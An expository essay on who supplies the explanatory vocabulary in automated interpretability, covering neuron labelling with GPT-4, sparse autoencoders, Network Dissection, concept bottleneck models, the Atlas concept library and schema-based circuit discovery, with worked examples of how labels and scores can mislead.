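# Who chooses the explanatory vocabulary when interpretability is automated

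## How automated interpretability works and where words enter it

Automated interpretability is the use of software, and increasingly of AI models, to find and describe what the parts of a neural network do. A neural network is a large set of numerical operations, arranged in layers. Its settings come from training on data rather than from a programmer's design, so nobody specifies what each part is for. Interpretability researchers first tried to work this out by hand, looking at one part at a time and noting which inputs activated it. Modern language models have far too many parts for that, so researchers have automated much of the searching and describing.

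The terms available to an explanation are its explanatory vocabulary. A program that looks for parts of a network that respond to dogs needs "dog" on its list of concepts. A researcher who marks the grammatical subject of every sentence before searching a network has already decided that subjects matter, and a language model that describes a neuron does so in English. Automation changes who or what picks these terms. This may remove some human bias, or it may only move the bias to where people are less likely to look. It also raises the problem of how to check an explanation that uses a concept no human had anticipated.

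### Neurons, heads, features and circuits

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The numbers its parts produce on a given input are called activations. The smallest part that people usually study is a neuron, which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up, passes the sum through a simple function and outputs one number per token. An attention head is larger and moves information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still favour because it is easy to handle, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

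A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, or that researchers think it represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples, and treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, counts any function from a network's internal state to a number as a feature, so a single neuron is one too.

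A circuit is a small part of the network's computation that is sufficient for one task. In the standard example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. It can be solved by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced most of this work to 26 attention heads in seven classes. "Duplicate token heads" detect that "John" appeared earlier, "S-inhibition heads" steer later heads away from "John", and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.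 *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a benchmark and reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model. The task is also now used to test AI agents that do interpretability research, as in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).

The evidence for what a head does comes largely from interventions, in which a researcher changes an activation and observes the effect on the output. In activation patching, the new value comes from a second run of the model. For example, a researcher can run the model on a copy of the sentence about Mary and John in which Vanessa replaces Mary, and save the output of one head. The researcher then runs the model on the original sentence, with the saved output in place of that head's own. If the prediction shifts towards Vanessa, the head carries information about the name. If nothing changes, the head may be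 irrelevant, or another part of the model may have compensated for it. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers that take over only when the usual ones are disabled. A knockout is a blunter intervention that replaces an activation with its average over many sentences.

Neurons are often poor units for this work because many respond to several unrelated things. One common explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features must share neurons. Researchers therefore turned to directions that combine many neurons, and built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find them.

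An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple design. From an activation vector x their SAE computes a list of coefficients, c = ReLU(Mx + b), where M and b are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds the vector as x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + …, where the dictionary entries f₁, f₂ and so on are the rows of M. Training minimises the loss

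L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The term ‖x − x̂‖² penalises poor reconstruction. The term ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients, and penalising it drives most of them to zero. A researcher sets the size of the dictionary and α, which fixes the balance between the two terms. When Cunningham and colleagues varied α, accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no kink in the curve to suggest one correct setting. The loss contains no term for meaning, so training yields numbered directions that a person or a language model must then describe in words.

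### Explain, simulate and score

OpenAI published the procedure that most later labelling work adapts in May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a larger sibling of GPT-2 small. Course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out how it works. For each neuron:

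1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 short excerpts of text, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the 20 excerpts on which it is highest.
2. Show excerpts from this set to GPT-4, the explainer, with the activation next to each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to. This is the label.
3. Give the label to GPT-4 again, now in the role of simulator, with text whose activations it cannot see, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
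4. Compare the predicted activations with the real ones. Their correlation is the score.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes a typical label, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Most labels predicted their neuron's activations poorly. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. Of 307,200 neurons, about 5,200 (fewer than one in fifty) had a label that captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations, a correlation of about 0.7. OpenAI's web page about the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports "over 1,000" labels scoring 0.8 or better and adds that most of these neurons are not very interesting. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger models, and GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones.

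These results are dated, but researchers still use the loop. Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, labelled all 458,752 neurons of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by generating many candidate labels for each neuron and keeping the best. On a subset that people had also labelled, the automated labels scored 0.61 on average and the human labels 0.55. (Their simulator was a different model, so these scores are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2.) Neuronpedia, a public database of features, documents a modified version of OpenAI's method on its *oai_token-act-pair* settings page. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) still treat scores of this general kind as the main way to judge how interpretable SAE features are.

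Simulation scoring is the correlation in step 4. Suppose a neuron responds to deadlines, and the test text is "Submissions are due September 1st". With invented activations on a scale from 0 to 10, and each word treated as one token, two rival labels might fare like this:

| | Submissions | are | due | September | 1st | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | |
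| Predicted from "deadlines for submissions" | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Predicted from "months of the year" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.26 |

The label about months is not wholly wrong, since the neuron does respond to "September", and it still earns a positive score.

Detection scoring is coarser. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, reasoned that an SAE feature is off almost everywhere, so a label should above all distinguish the texts that activate the feature from those that do not. A scorer model gets the label and a set of whole passages, and marks each passage as activating or not. EleutherAI, the group behind this work, gives examples of a feature that responds to idioms, including "over the moon" and "till the cows come home". Suppose the scorer sees two passages containing these idioms and two that leave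 the feature off, "the moon rose over the barn" and "the cows came home at six". With the label "idioms", it can get all four right. With the label "moons and cows", it marks all four as activating and gets two right, which is no better than chance. If the two inactive passages had been about invoices and rainfall, however, the scorer would have got all four right with "moons and cows" too.

Paulo and colleagues found that simulation and detection scores agree with human ratings about equally well (rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.59), and that detection costs at most a fifth as much. Detection is also more lenient, because the scorer doesn't have to identify which word in the passage activated the feature.

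### Four points at which a vocabulary enters

Although this loop has no list of approved concepts, people make decisions at four points that limit what a label can be. Other methods of interpretation involve the same four points.

Researchers choose the units before anyone writes a label. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of attention heads and left aside the network's other main component, the blocks of neurons between the attention layers. Yet the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out all of those blocks after the first. Whatever the blocks contribute has no name in the circuit. An SAE dictionary leaves a remainder as well. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer of a small model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. (Which entries the dictionary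 holds also depends partly on the random start of training.)

Bills and colleagues also used the labels to adjust the units being labelled. They began with random directions in one layer, then repeatedly relabelled each one and adjusted it to better fit the simulator's predictions. The average score in that layer was 0.147 for neurons and 0.718 for the adjusted directions. The procedure is impressive as a search for describable directions but much weaker as a survey of the layer, because it moves away from anything GPT-4 cannot describe.

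Vocabulary also enters through the way researchers group or contrast inputs. Wang and colleagues computed the averages for their knockouts over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average keeps whatever is constant across the sentences and removes only what varies. One name always occurs twice in the original sentences, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was a duplicate, and the heads that supply it might well have seemed to have no effect. The invoices and rainfall above are an example of the same problem in a labelling task.

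The selection of examples has a similar effect on the explainer. Paulo and colleagues found that a feature's strongest activations lead to precise labels that miss its weaker ones, while examples from the whole range can lead to labels too broad to be useful. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, for simulation scores on Pythia-160M, a small language model, the random draw of excerpts accounted for 59% of the variance and the design of the SAE for less than 7%. The ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another, which suggests that picking the "most interpretable" features from a single draw is largely random.

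The way the task is set up also limits which terms the label writer can use. Bills and colleagues asked for short English descriptions of the text a neuron responds to, which excludes what the neuron does next. OpenAI notes that a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. Paulo and colleagues found an SAE feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. English has a word for this feature, and the explainer could find it once it saw the feature's effect on the output. The format matters too. One short label suits a unit with one meaning, and *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system that splits a neuron's label into several.

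A score can only rank the labels that the explainer wrote, even within a given format. Choi and colleagues show five candidate labels for a single neuron. "Specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, and a label about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The highest-scoring label, at 0.86, was a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". Without it, the top label would have been a description of capital letters, at 0.28.

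The last of the four is the standard for a good explanation. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) construct a case in which OpenAI's standard fails. In it, a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but it can still get a perfect score, because the score is based on five excerpts with top activations and five drawn at random, and a random excerpt will hardly ever contain "2001". Huang and colleagues then tested 300 real labels that had scored at least 0.8. On average, only 64% of the test strings that fitted a label activated its neuron, and only 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the label.

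They also tested whether the neurons had the causal effects their labels implied. If a neuron represents years, then patching its activation from one prompt of the form "The year after 2023 is" into another with a different year should change the model's answer accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons had this effect. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that a network may not use a feature even if words describe it well. They add that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, features whose activations were hard to predict from a label had causal effects that were, on average, slightly easier to describe.

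### Two kinds of bias

A vocabulary can fail by making something impossible to state. The reputation feature is a mild case, because a change of format fixed it. OpenAI includes a harder case in its list of limitations, where it says that a neuron could represent a single concept "that humans don't understand or have words for". Such a neuron would get a low score, but so would a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, or one whose explainer misread the examples. A low score therefore shows that a label failed, but not whether a better one exists in English, and researchers disagree about how to tell these cases apart.

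A vocabulary can also supply a familiar name for something that only resembles what the name describes. This is harder to notice because the label makes sense and may score highly. Huang and colleagues list several such cases among their 300. The neuron labelled "reflexive pronouns related to people or entities" responded to "themselves" and part of "doorknob", but not to "herself". One labelled "color-related words" responded to "violet" but not "magenta", and was active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery. What these neurons respond to overlaps with an English category but doesn't match it. Everyday words are also vague, which makes it easier for a label to fit. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003 before they could test a label that used the phrase, and they suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better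 than English.

The two failures call for different checks. To find what a vocabulary leaves out, a researcher has to look at what the explanation doesn't account for. Catching a borrowed name requires testing cases where the unit would not behave as its name suggests, such as "herself" and "doorknob." Neither check happens automatically when the same kind of model writes and grades the label.

Three questions therefore apply to any automated explanation, and to older, handmade ones: who supplied the terms, what could not be found using them, and what test would show that something was missed? For the circuit behind "Mary", Wang and colleagues supplied the terms themselves, including the names of the heads. Their method could not have found a step outside the attention heads. They devised a completeness test to check whether the circuit contained every part the model uses for the task. The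 circuit failed the most demanding version, so the account is missing something, but the test does not show what.

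## Matching neurons to a fixed list of concepts

A program can label a neuron by choosing from a fixed list of concepts instead of writing text. Such a list is the most restrictive kind of explanatory vocabulary, and researchers used this approach before language models labelled neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) applied it to networks that classify images. The method is now mostly of historical interest, but its list is easy to inspect.

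The list came from Broden, a collection of images that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. People had already marked the objects, parts and materials in most of the images, often pixel by pixel. Broden has 1,376 entries, made up of 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours, though a diagram of the method gives 1,197 tests per unit. Bau and colleagues reduced each entry to an English word, merged synonyms, and dropped anything with fewer than ten example images. They also ignored position, so "left front cat leg" became "cat" and "leg", and a unit that responded only to left legs could at best get the label "leg".

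### Scoring the overlap

The units are channels of a convolutional network, each of which produces a map of activations covering the whole image. For each unit k, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed across the image set. They enlarged each map to the size of its image and kept the pixels above the threshold. The result is a mask, M_k(x), which marks where in image x the unit responds strongly. The annotation for concept c supplies a second mask, L_c(x). The score is the intersection of the two masks divided by their union:

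IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The bars denote pixel counts, and the sums run over all images with annotations of the same category as c. The unit gets the name of the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

This threshold is low, since two masks of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. But it can exclude common concepts, because a unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the image area. A colour that fills more than an eighth of all pixels can't reach 0.04 even if the unit's whole mask lies inside it.

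Bau and colleagues found that the units in one layer line up with listed concepts more than chance would produce, even with a low bar for a match and more than a thousand names on the list. They replaced the layer's 256 units with random mixtures of them, chosen so that the layer kept all of its information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

The list was still too short. Bau and colleagues took units that people could describe consistently and asked raters whether the automated label fitted. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automated labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low result for automated labels to Broden's limited set of colours and textures. For one unit in a middle layer, a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the program chose "crosswalk".

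For example, suppose the image set has 100 million pixels, so a unit's mask covers 500,000 of them. The unit tracks horizontal lines, which are not on the list.

| Concept | On the list? | Area (thousands of pixels) | Overlap with the unit's mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal lines | no | 600 | 450 | 0.69 |
| Crosswalk | yes | 400 | 60 | 0.07 |
| Window blind | yes | 300 | 20 | 0.03 |

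The program never computes the first row, so it labels the unit "crosswalk". If the image set had fewer street scenes, with crosswalks covering 160,000 pixels and overlapping the mask in 24,000, the score would be 24 / (500 + 160 − 24), or 0.038, and the same unit in the same network would count as uninterpretable. Pictures of railings and bookshelves would show that the "crosswalk" label is wrong, but if the unit had no label to test, somebody would have to look at the images that activate it. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks.

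### Longer lists and new authors

Adding a concept to Broden required human annotators to mark it in images. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoided this work by using CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, to score how well a text fits an image. Its default list was the 20,000 most common English words, so the terms were selected by frequency, and CLIP's scores replaced annotators' judgments about which images each term applied to. For each unit, the program picks a word that fits the images that activate the unit most strongly, and it penalizes words that would also fit many other units.

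Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much the list matters. They labelled the final layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, where every unit stands for a known class such as "sea lion". They then used a language model to score how similar each label's meaning was to the class name, with 1 as a perfect match. The images and matching procedure stayed the same, but the average score rose from 0.42 with Broden's names to 0.53 with the 20,000 words and 0.97 with the class names themselves, so most of the error came from the list. However, nobody has a set of correct names to add for a network's middle layers.

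CLIP-Dissect can mislabel a unit even when the right word is on its list. It labelled one unit "zebra" that was probably detecting stripes, although it had used "stripes" for another unit. It labelled a different unit "underwater" that probably responded to blue, a mistake human annotators also made. Oikarinen and Weng attribute such errors to a failure to separate a concept from the objects that usually come with it.

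They also set a minimum score, below which they call a neuron uninterpretable. This excluded 22% of the neurons in ResNet-50 and 30% in a second network. They conclude that these neurons have no simple explanation, which seems too strong. On a scale from 0 (the label doesn't match the images) to 1 (it does), labels below the cut-off still averaged 0.53, compared with 0.75 above it. A neuron may also fall below the cut-off because its explanation takes two words, or because CLIP can't recognize the subject.

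In a concept bottleneck model, each unit in one layer is trained to represent a concept from a list, and the network classifies the image from those units alone. This makes the list part of the network instead of a description added afterwards. Domain experts chose the concepts in early versions, but language models later took over. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to.

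They then deleted any concept that was longer than 30 characters, too close in meaning to a class name or another concept, or weakly matched by CLIP to the training images. After training the layer, they also removed concepts that its units had not learned. This left 128 concepts for CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, and 4,505 for ImageNet, which has a thousand.

GPT-3 received the class names but not the images. If every photograph of one bird species carried the same photographer's logo, an ordinary classifier might learn to use the logo, but nothing in the species' name would lead GPT-3 to list it. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) still uses two of the same three prompts and the 30-character limit, but with GPT-4. CLIP typically determines where the concepts apply, which introduces further errors. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026)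 describes CLIP's concept labels as noisy and often incomplete.

### Atlas

Atlas is a much larger list, made for text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built it for Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that computes its output partly through named concepts. They made the list in three steps, using Mistral-Small, an open-weight language model, at each one:

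1. Tagging. They divided 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and Mistral-Small tagged each passage for such things as topic, purpose and tone. A passage about fishing in a Pokémon cartoon received "anime", "storytelling", "lighthearted" and "fishing-techniques", among others. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Clustering. A second program grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would fall together. Mistral-Small rated the coherence of each cluster, and Madsen and colleagues discarded about 17,000 that scored too low.
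3. Naming. Mistral-Small read 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and wrote a name of up to six words, with a one-sentence description. After merging near-duplicates, Madsen and colleagues had about 33,600 concepts. They added some 130 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment-related content from fixed lists, for a total of 33,732.

A smaller model then learned to assign these labels and applied them to the training text.

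People chose the documents and the kinds of tag, while Mistral-Small supplied nearly all the words. Madsen and colleagues picked it mainly because it kept to the required format over millions of prompts. Later steps can't recover a concept that the tagging missed. The tagging is likely to miss an idea that only becomes apparent over several pages, because a passage of web text is about 150 tokens long. Mistral-Small could also easily misclassify an unfamiliar but real concept as incoherent, which would put it among the 17,000 clusters that the coherence filter discarded.

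Madsen and colleagues worried more about the opposite error, in which a language model gives a fluent name to a pattern that no person would recognise. For instance, a cluster of tags that share only the word "bank" might become "banking and riverside commerce". They tested the names on people because a second language model might well approve a name like this.

The test used word lists in place of the original tags. For each concept c, Madsen and colleagues ranked words by their lift,

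lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

which is how much more common word w is in passages with that concept than in all passages. A word that makes up one in 500 words in those passages and one in 100,000 overall has a lift of 200.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the high-lift words for 100 concepts drawn from across the library's subject areas. They wrote their own name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 how well the words formed a recognisable concept. Of 303 ratings, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2.

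In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well several candidate names fit the word lists for 34 of the concepts. They did not know where the names came from, and none rated a name they had written.

| Candidate name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas name | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |
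| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

This is good evidence that Atlas names are not arbitrary. Mistral-Small wrote its names from tags, without these word lists, yet they fitted the words better than names people wrote while looking at the lists. But the study tested only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand, and Madsen and colleagues say it doesn't validate each entry.

The concepts with the least coherent word lists are harder to judge. Atlas names beat human names there too, by 0.22 points, but this could reflect the problem the study was looking for, which is a convincing name for a meaningless list. Madsen and colleagues argue that the model was naming real structure, because its advantage was larger, at over 0.5 points, where the words were clearer. That is reasonable for Atlas as a whole, but it does not show which of the weaker entries are real concepts. The study also could not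 find missing concepts, because every word list started from a concept already in Atlas.

### Measuring completeness

Researchers can look for such gaps with completeness measures, which estimate how much of a model's behaviour the concepts account for. A crude version compares accuracy with and without the concept list. The label-free bottleneck model of Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues classified 72% of ImageNet pictures correctly, against 76% for an ordinary network. Part of the difference arises because the bottleneck model is also limited to a few concepts per class. An ordinary network with a similar restriction on its final layer, but no concept list, scored 74%.

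Accuracy can also hide a gap. If a classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, a list of animal features might give the right answer for most pictures and still miss what the classifier does. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, therefore compare the concepts with the model's own outputs, including its mistakes. They write the model as f(x) = g(h(x)), where h turns an input into activations and g turns the activations into an output. An encoder E turns the activations into concept values, C(x) = E(h(x)). The model completeness error is

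MCE = inf_η RMSE(f, η ∘ C)

Here η is any function from concept values to outputs, RMSE is the root mean squared difference over the inputs, and "inf" means the lowest error that any choice of η can approach.

Suppose a model scores four pictures for "vehicle", giving the car and the bus 0.9, the boat 0.7 and the dog 0.1. The only concept on the list is "has wheels", yes or no. Any η must give the boat and the dog the same score. The best shared score is 0.4, which is off by 0.3 for both, so the completeness error is √((0.3² + 0.3²) / 4), or about 0.21. The model evidently uses something besides wheels. But adding "water", "hull" or "fur" to the list would each reduce the error to zero, so we can't tell from the error which of them the model uses, if any. The errors on individual pictures do at least show which ones to examine.

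Nobody can try every possible η, so Kůr and colleagues also derive limits that are easier to compute. These apply when a decoder can rebuild the activations from the concept values:

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L_g × RE

RE is the error in the reconstructed activations, FE is the resulting error in the model's output, and L_g is the most that g can amplify a change. In tests on ResNet-50, with concepts learned from activations instead of taken from a list, FE was only a tenth to a quarter of the upper limit. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the output. A large reconstruction error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an important concept is missing.

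A low completeness error doesn't show that the concepts have the right names. Since η can be any function, a single number that differed for every input would be perfectly complete and mean nothing to a reader. Kůr and colleagues therefore say that the meaning of concepts needs a separate evaluation. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) tested this for concepts learned without a list by asking 72 people to choose a picture that fitted a concept, spot one that didn't belong, and name what the pictures had in common.

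De Santis and colleagues assume that this problem doesn't arise when people define the concepts in advance. Madsen and colleagues give a counterexample in which a unit named "sports" also carries information about gender. This is known as concept leakage, and it can make a list look more complete than it is, because a missing concept still reaches the output under another concept's name.

Steerling-8B has separate components for whatever Atlas leaves out. It represents each internal state as a sum of named concepts, a set of unnamed concepts three times as large that it learned in training, and a residual. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts contribute 0.876 of the output on average, but this score includes the unnamed ones. If the named concepts contributed 2, the unnamed ones 6 and the residual 1, the score would be 8/9, or 0.89, although the named concepts accounted for only 2/9.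 Removing the residual would automatically raise the score to 1, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model performed worse without it.

The unnamed concepts are more useful than an error score for finding what is missing, because a researcher can look up the text that activates each one. Some may be Atlas concepts that the labelling missed, and the rest would need names that Atlas doesn't have.

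## Labelling parts of a sentence before searching for a circuit

Concept lists name what a unit responds to, but researchers searching for a circuit also need names for parts of a text, because they run the search on hundreds of sentences and must decide which words in one correspond to which words in another. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) made this decision explicit with a schema, which divides every example in a dataset into the same named spans. They also had a language model write schemas and compared them with schemas designed by people.

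The search treats the model as a graph. Its nodes are attention heads, blocks of neurons, the input and the output, and an edge connects two nodes if information passes directly from one to the other. Every node has a separate copy at each token position, so the graph is large. For sentences like the one about Mary and John, it has about 593,000 edges on average in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

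A circuit should explain a whole task, so researchers score each edge on many sentences and average the results. This is simple if the sentences line up, but "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and "The Black Plague lasted from 1346 to 13" do not. If each word is one token, the third token is "lasted" in the first sentence and "Plague" in the second, so an average over third tokens would combine a verb with half of a name.

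### Scoring the edges

The direct way to score an edge is activation patching with a second, counterfactual sentence, but repeating this for every edge is slow. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced a faster estimate called edge attribution patching. For an edge e from node u to node v, and a sentence x, it is

g(e) = M(x | e patched) − M(x) ≈ (z_u* − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v M(x)

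M(x) is the quantity under study, such as the gap between the model's outputs for "Mary" and "John". The vectors z_u and z_u* are u's outputs on the original and counterfactual sentences, and the gradient ∇_v M(x) is the rate at which M changes with v's input. If patching would move u's output by 2 units in a direction where M falls by 0.5 per unit, the estimated change in M is −1. This estimate is a straight-line approximation, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of its error to how the rest of the network responds to the change.

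The 2023 method ignored position, so it gave each edge a single score summed over all tokens. Haklay and colleagues point out two errors this can cause. In cancellation, an edge with effects of +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a score of zero. In overestimation, an edge with small effects at many positions scores higher than an edge with one large effect.

They measured cancellation and overestimation in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task. To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges once by summing absolute values throughout, and once by letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions within each sentence. The top 1% of the two rankings differed in 17.1% of their edges, compared with 3.9% when they used one method on different subsets of the data. To measure overestimation, they compared the ranking by summed absolute values with a ranking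 by each edge's largest absolute value in a sentence. The top 1% differed in 17.5% of their edges, compared with 3.6% in the control.

These figures show that how scores are added up changes the ranking far more than sampling noise does, but not which ranking is better. To test that, Haklay and colleagues used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 41. All the sentences in this dataset have the same number of tokens, so position-specific scores can be averaged without a schema. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from the older method but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Some of this reduction is automatic, because the older method must keep an edge at every position or at none.

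The formula above covers only edges within a single position, but attention heads move information between positions. Haklay and colleagues therefore calculate how a head's output at one position would change if a single component of its attention calculation came from the counterfactual sentence, and multiply that change by the gradient. This extension, position-aware edge attribution patching, separately scores the content a head copies from an earlier word and the two components that determine how much weight that word gets.

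### From positions to spans

A schema extends the method to sentences of different lengths. It labels both "War" and "Black Plague" as "Subject", although the first is one token and the second is two or more. Every token must belong to exactly one span, the tokens in a span must be adjacent, and the spans must come in the same order in every sentence.

The search then runs on a smaller graph with one position per span. For an edge e in this graph, let f_x(e) be the set of matching token-level edges in sentence x. These connect the same two nodes and have their ends in the right spans. With D as the dataset and |D| as the number of sentences in it, the score is

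g_S(e) = (1/|D|) Σ_{x∈D} Σ_{e′∈f_x(e)} g_x(e′)

The inner sum adds the scores within the spans, and the outer sum averages over sentences. Suppose an edge scores 0.3 at "war", 0.2 at "Black" and 0.5 at "Plague". Its score at "Subject" is 0.3 in the first sentence and 0.7 in the second, for an average of 0.5.

Haklay and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the model's output at the last token. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit so far. To test the circuit on a sentence, they replace each span-level edge with all the token-level edges it stands for.

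The inner sum still mixes positive and negative scores, so they can cancel within any span of more than one token. A schema with broad spans can therefore hide an important edge.

Haklay and colleagues print two schemas for the indirect object task. In one, the span "Primary Subjects" covers all of "Jason and Crystal" in "While Jason and Crystal were commuting to the hospital, Jason gave a kiss to". The other has separate spans for "First Person", "Conjunction" and "Second Person". The scores below are invented to show the effect this difference can have. Edge A passes on whichever name it reads. Patching it at "Crystal" weakens the right answer, while patching it at "Jason" weakens the wrong one. Edge B has a slight effect at every position.

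| Edge | Score at "Jason" | Score at "and" | Score at "Crystal" | Total for "Primary Subjects" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | 0 | −5 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

With three separate spans, the search ranks edge A at "Crystal" first and edge A at "Jason" second. With one broad span, it ranks edge B above edge A, and choosing B adds three token-level edges to the circuit instead of one. A researcher who saw only the broad-span result would have no reason to suspect that A matters, because the name "Primary Subjects" seems reasonable and A's score is close to zero.

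The same problem affected how Haklay and colleagues set up the task. The indirect object is the first name in some sentences and the second in others. Since a schema needs a fixed order, they split the sentences into two datasets and searched each separately. One schema could cover both datasets if the two names shared a span, but the researchers note that this "mixes signals from both token positions".

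Boundaries also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. GPT-2 small reads the start year 1741 as "17" and "41", so a schema can give the last two digits a span of their own. Llama-3-8B splits four-digit years into three digits and one, and no schema made of whole tokens could isolate "41" there. (Llama-3-8B also fails the task in this format, so Haklay and colleagues left it out.)

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patches attention heads at each token of a model's written reasoning, then pools the results by part of speech because the effects at single tokens are too noisy to interpret. This puts all nouns in one group, whatever their role in the argument. If a head has opposite effects on the noun that states a problem and the noun that answers it, the pooled result could show little effect.

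### Schemas written by a language model

Designing a schema takes knowledge of both the dataset and the model being studied, so Haklay and colleagues automated this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Claude saw three groups of five sentences and wrote a schema for each group. It then merged the three schemas into one and tried to apply it to all 15 sentences, with up to three attempts at each. If it failed on 20% or more of them, the process started again. Once a schema passed, Claude applied it to the full dataset, one sentence at a time.

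The prompt specifies "meaningful spans" based on syntax and semantics, with a separate span for the last token of every sentence. That last token is one of five roles that Wang and colleagues had picked out by hand in their study of GPT-2 small. Claude named the spans and set most of their boundaries, but people had already chosen the kind of division.

In this version, Claude is given only the sentences, so it would write the same kind of schema for GPT-2 small as for Llama-3-8B. Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a second version that adds a mask, a row of ones and zeros marking the tokens that most affect the studied model's output. They score each token by multiplying its embedding (the vector that represents it at the input) by the gradient of M and taking the size of the result. They then normalise the scores and mark every token that scores above average. The scores measure how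 sensitive the output is to each token and don't use the model's attention weights. They prompt Claude to give a token its own span if the mask marks it in many sentences.

The mask can change where spans begin and end, but their names still come from English grammar. The prompt asks for a title of one to three words and a description based on "syntax, semantics, or another relevant aspect", and forbids any mention of the mask. In one printed example, the mask marks "afterwards" in three of five sentences, and Claude's schema puts such words in a span called "Time Transition". That title describes the word's role in the sentence, but GPT-2 small may depend on the word for a different reason. A reader who sees only the finished schema can't tell which spans the mask helped to create.

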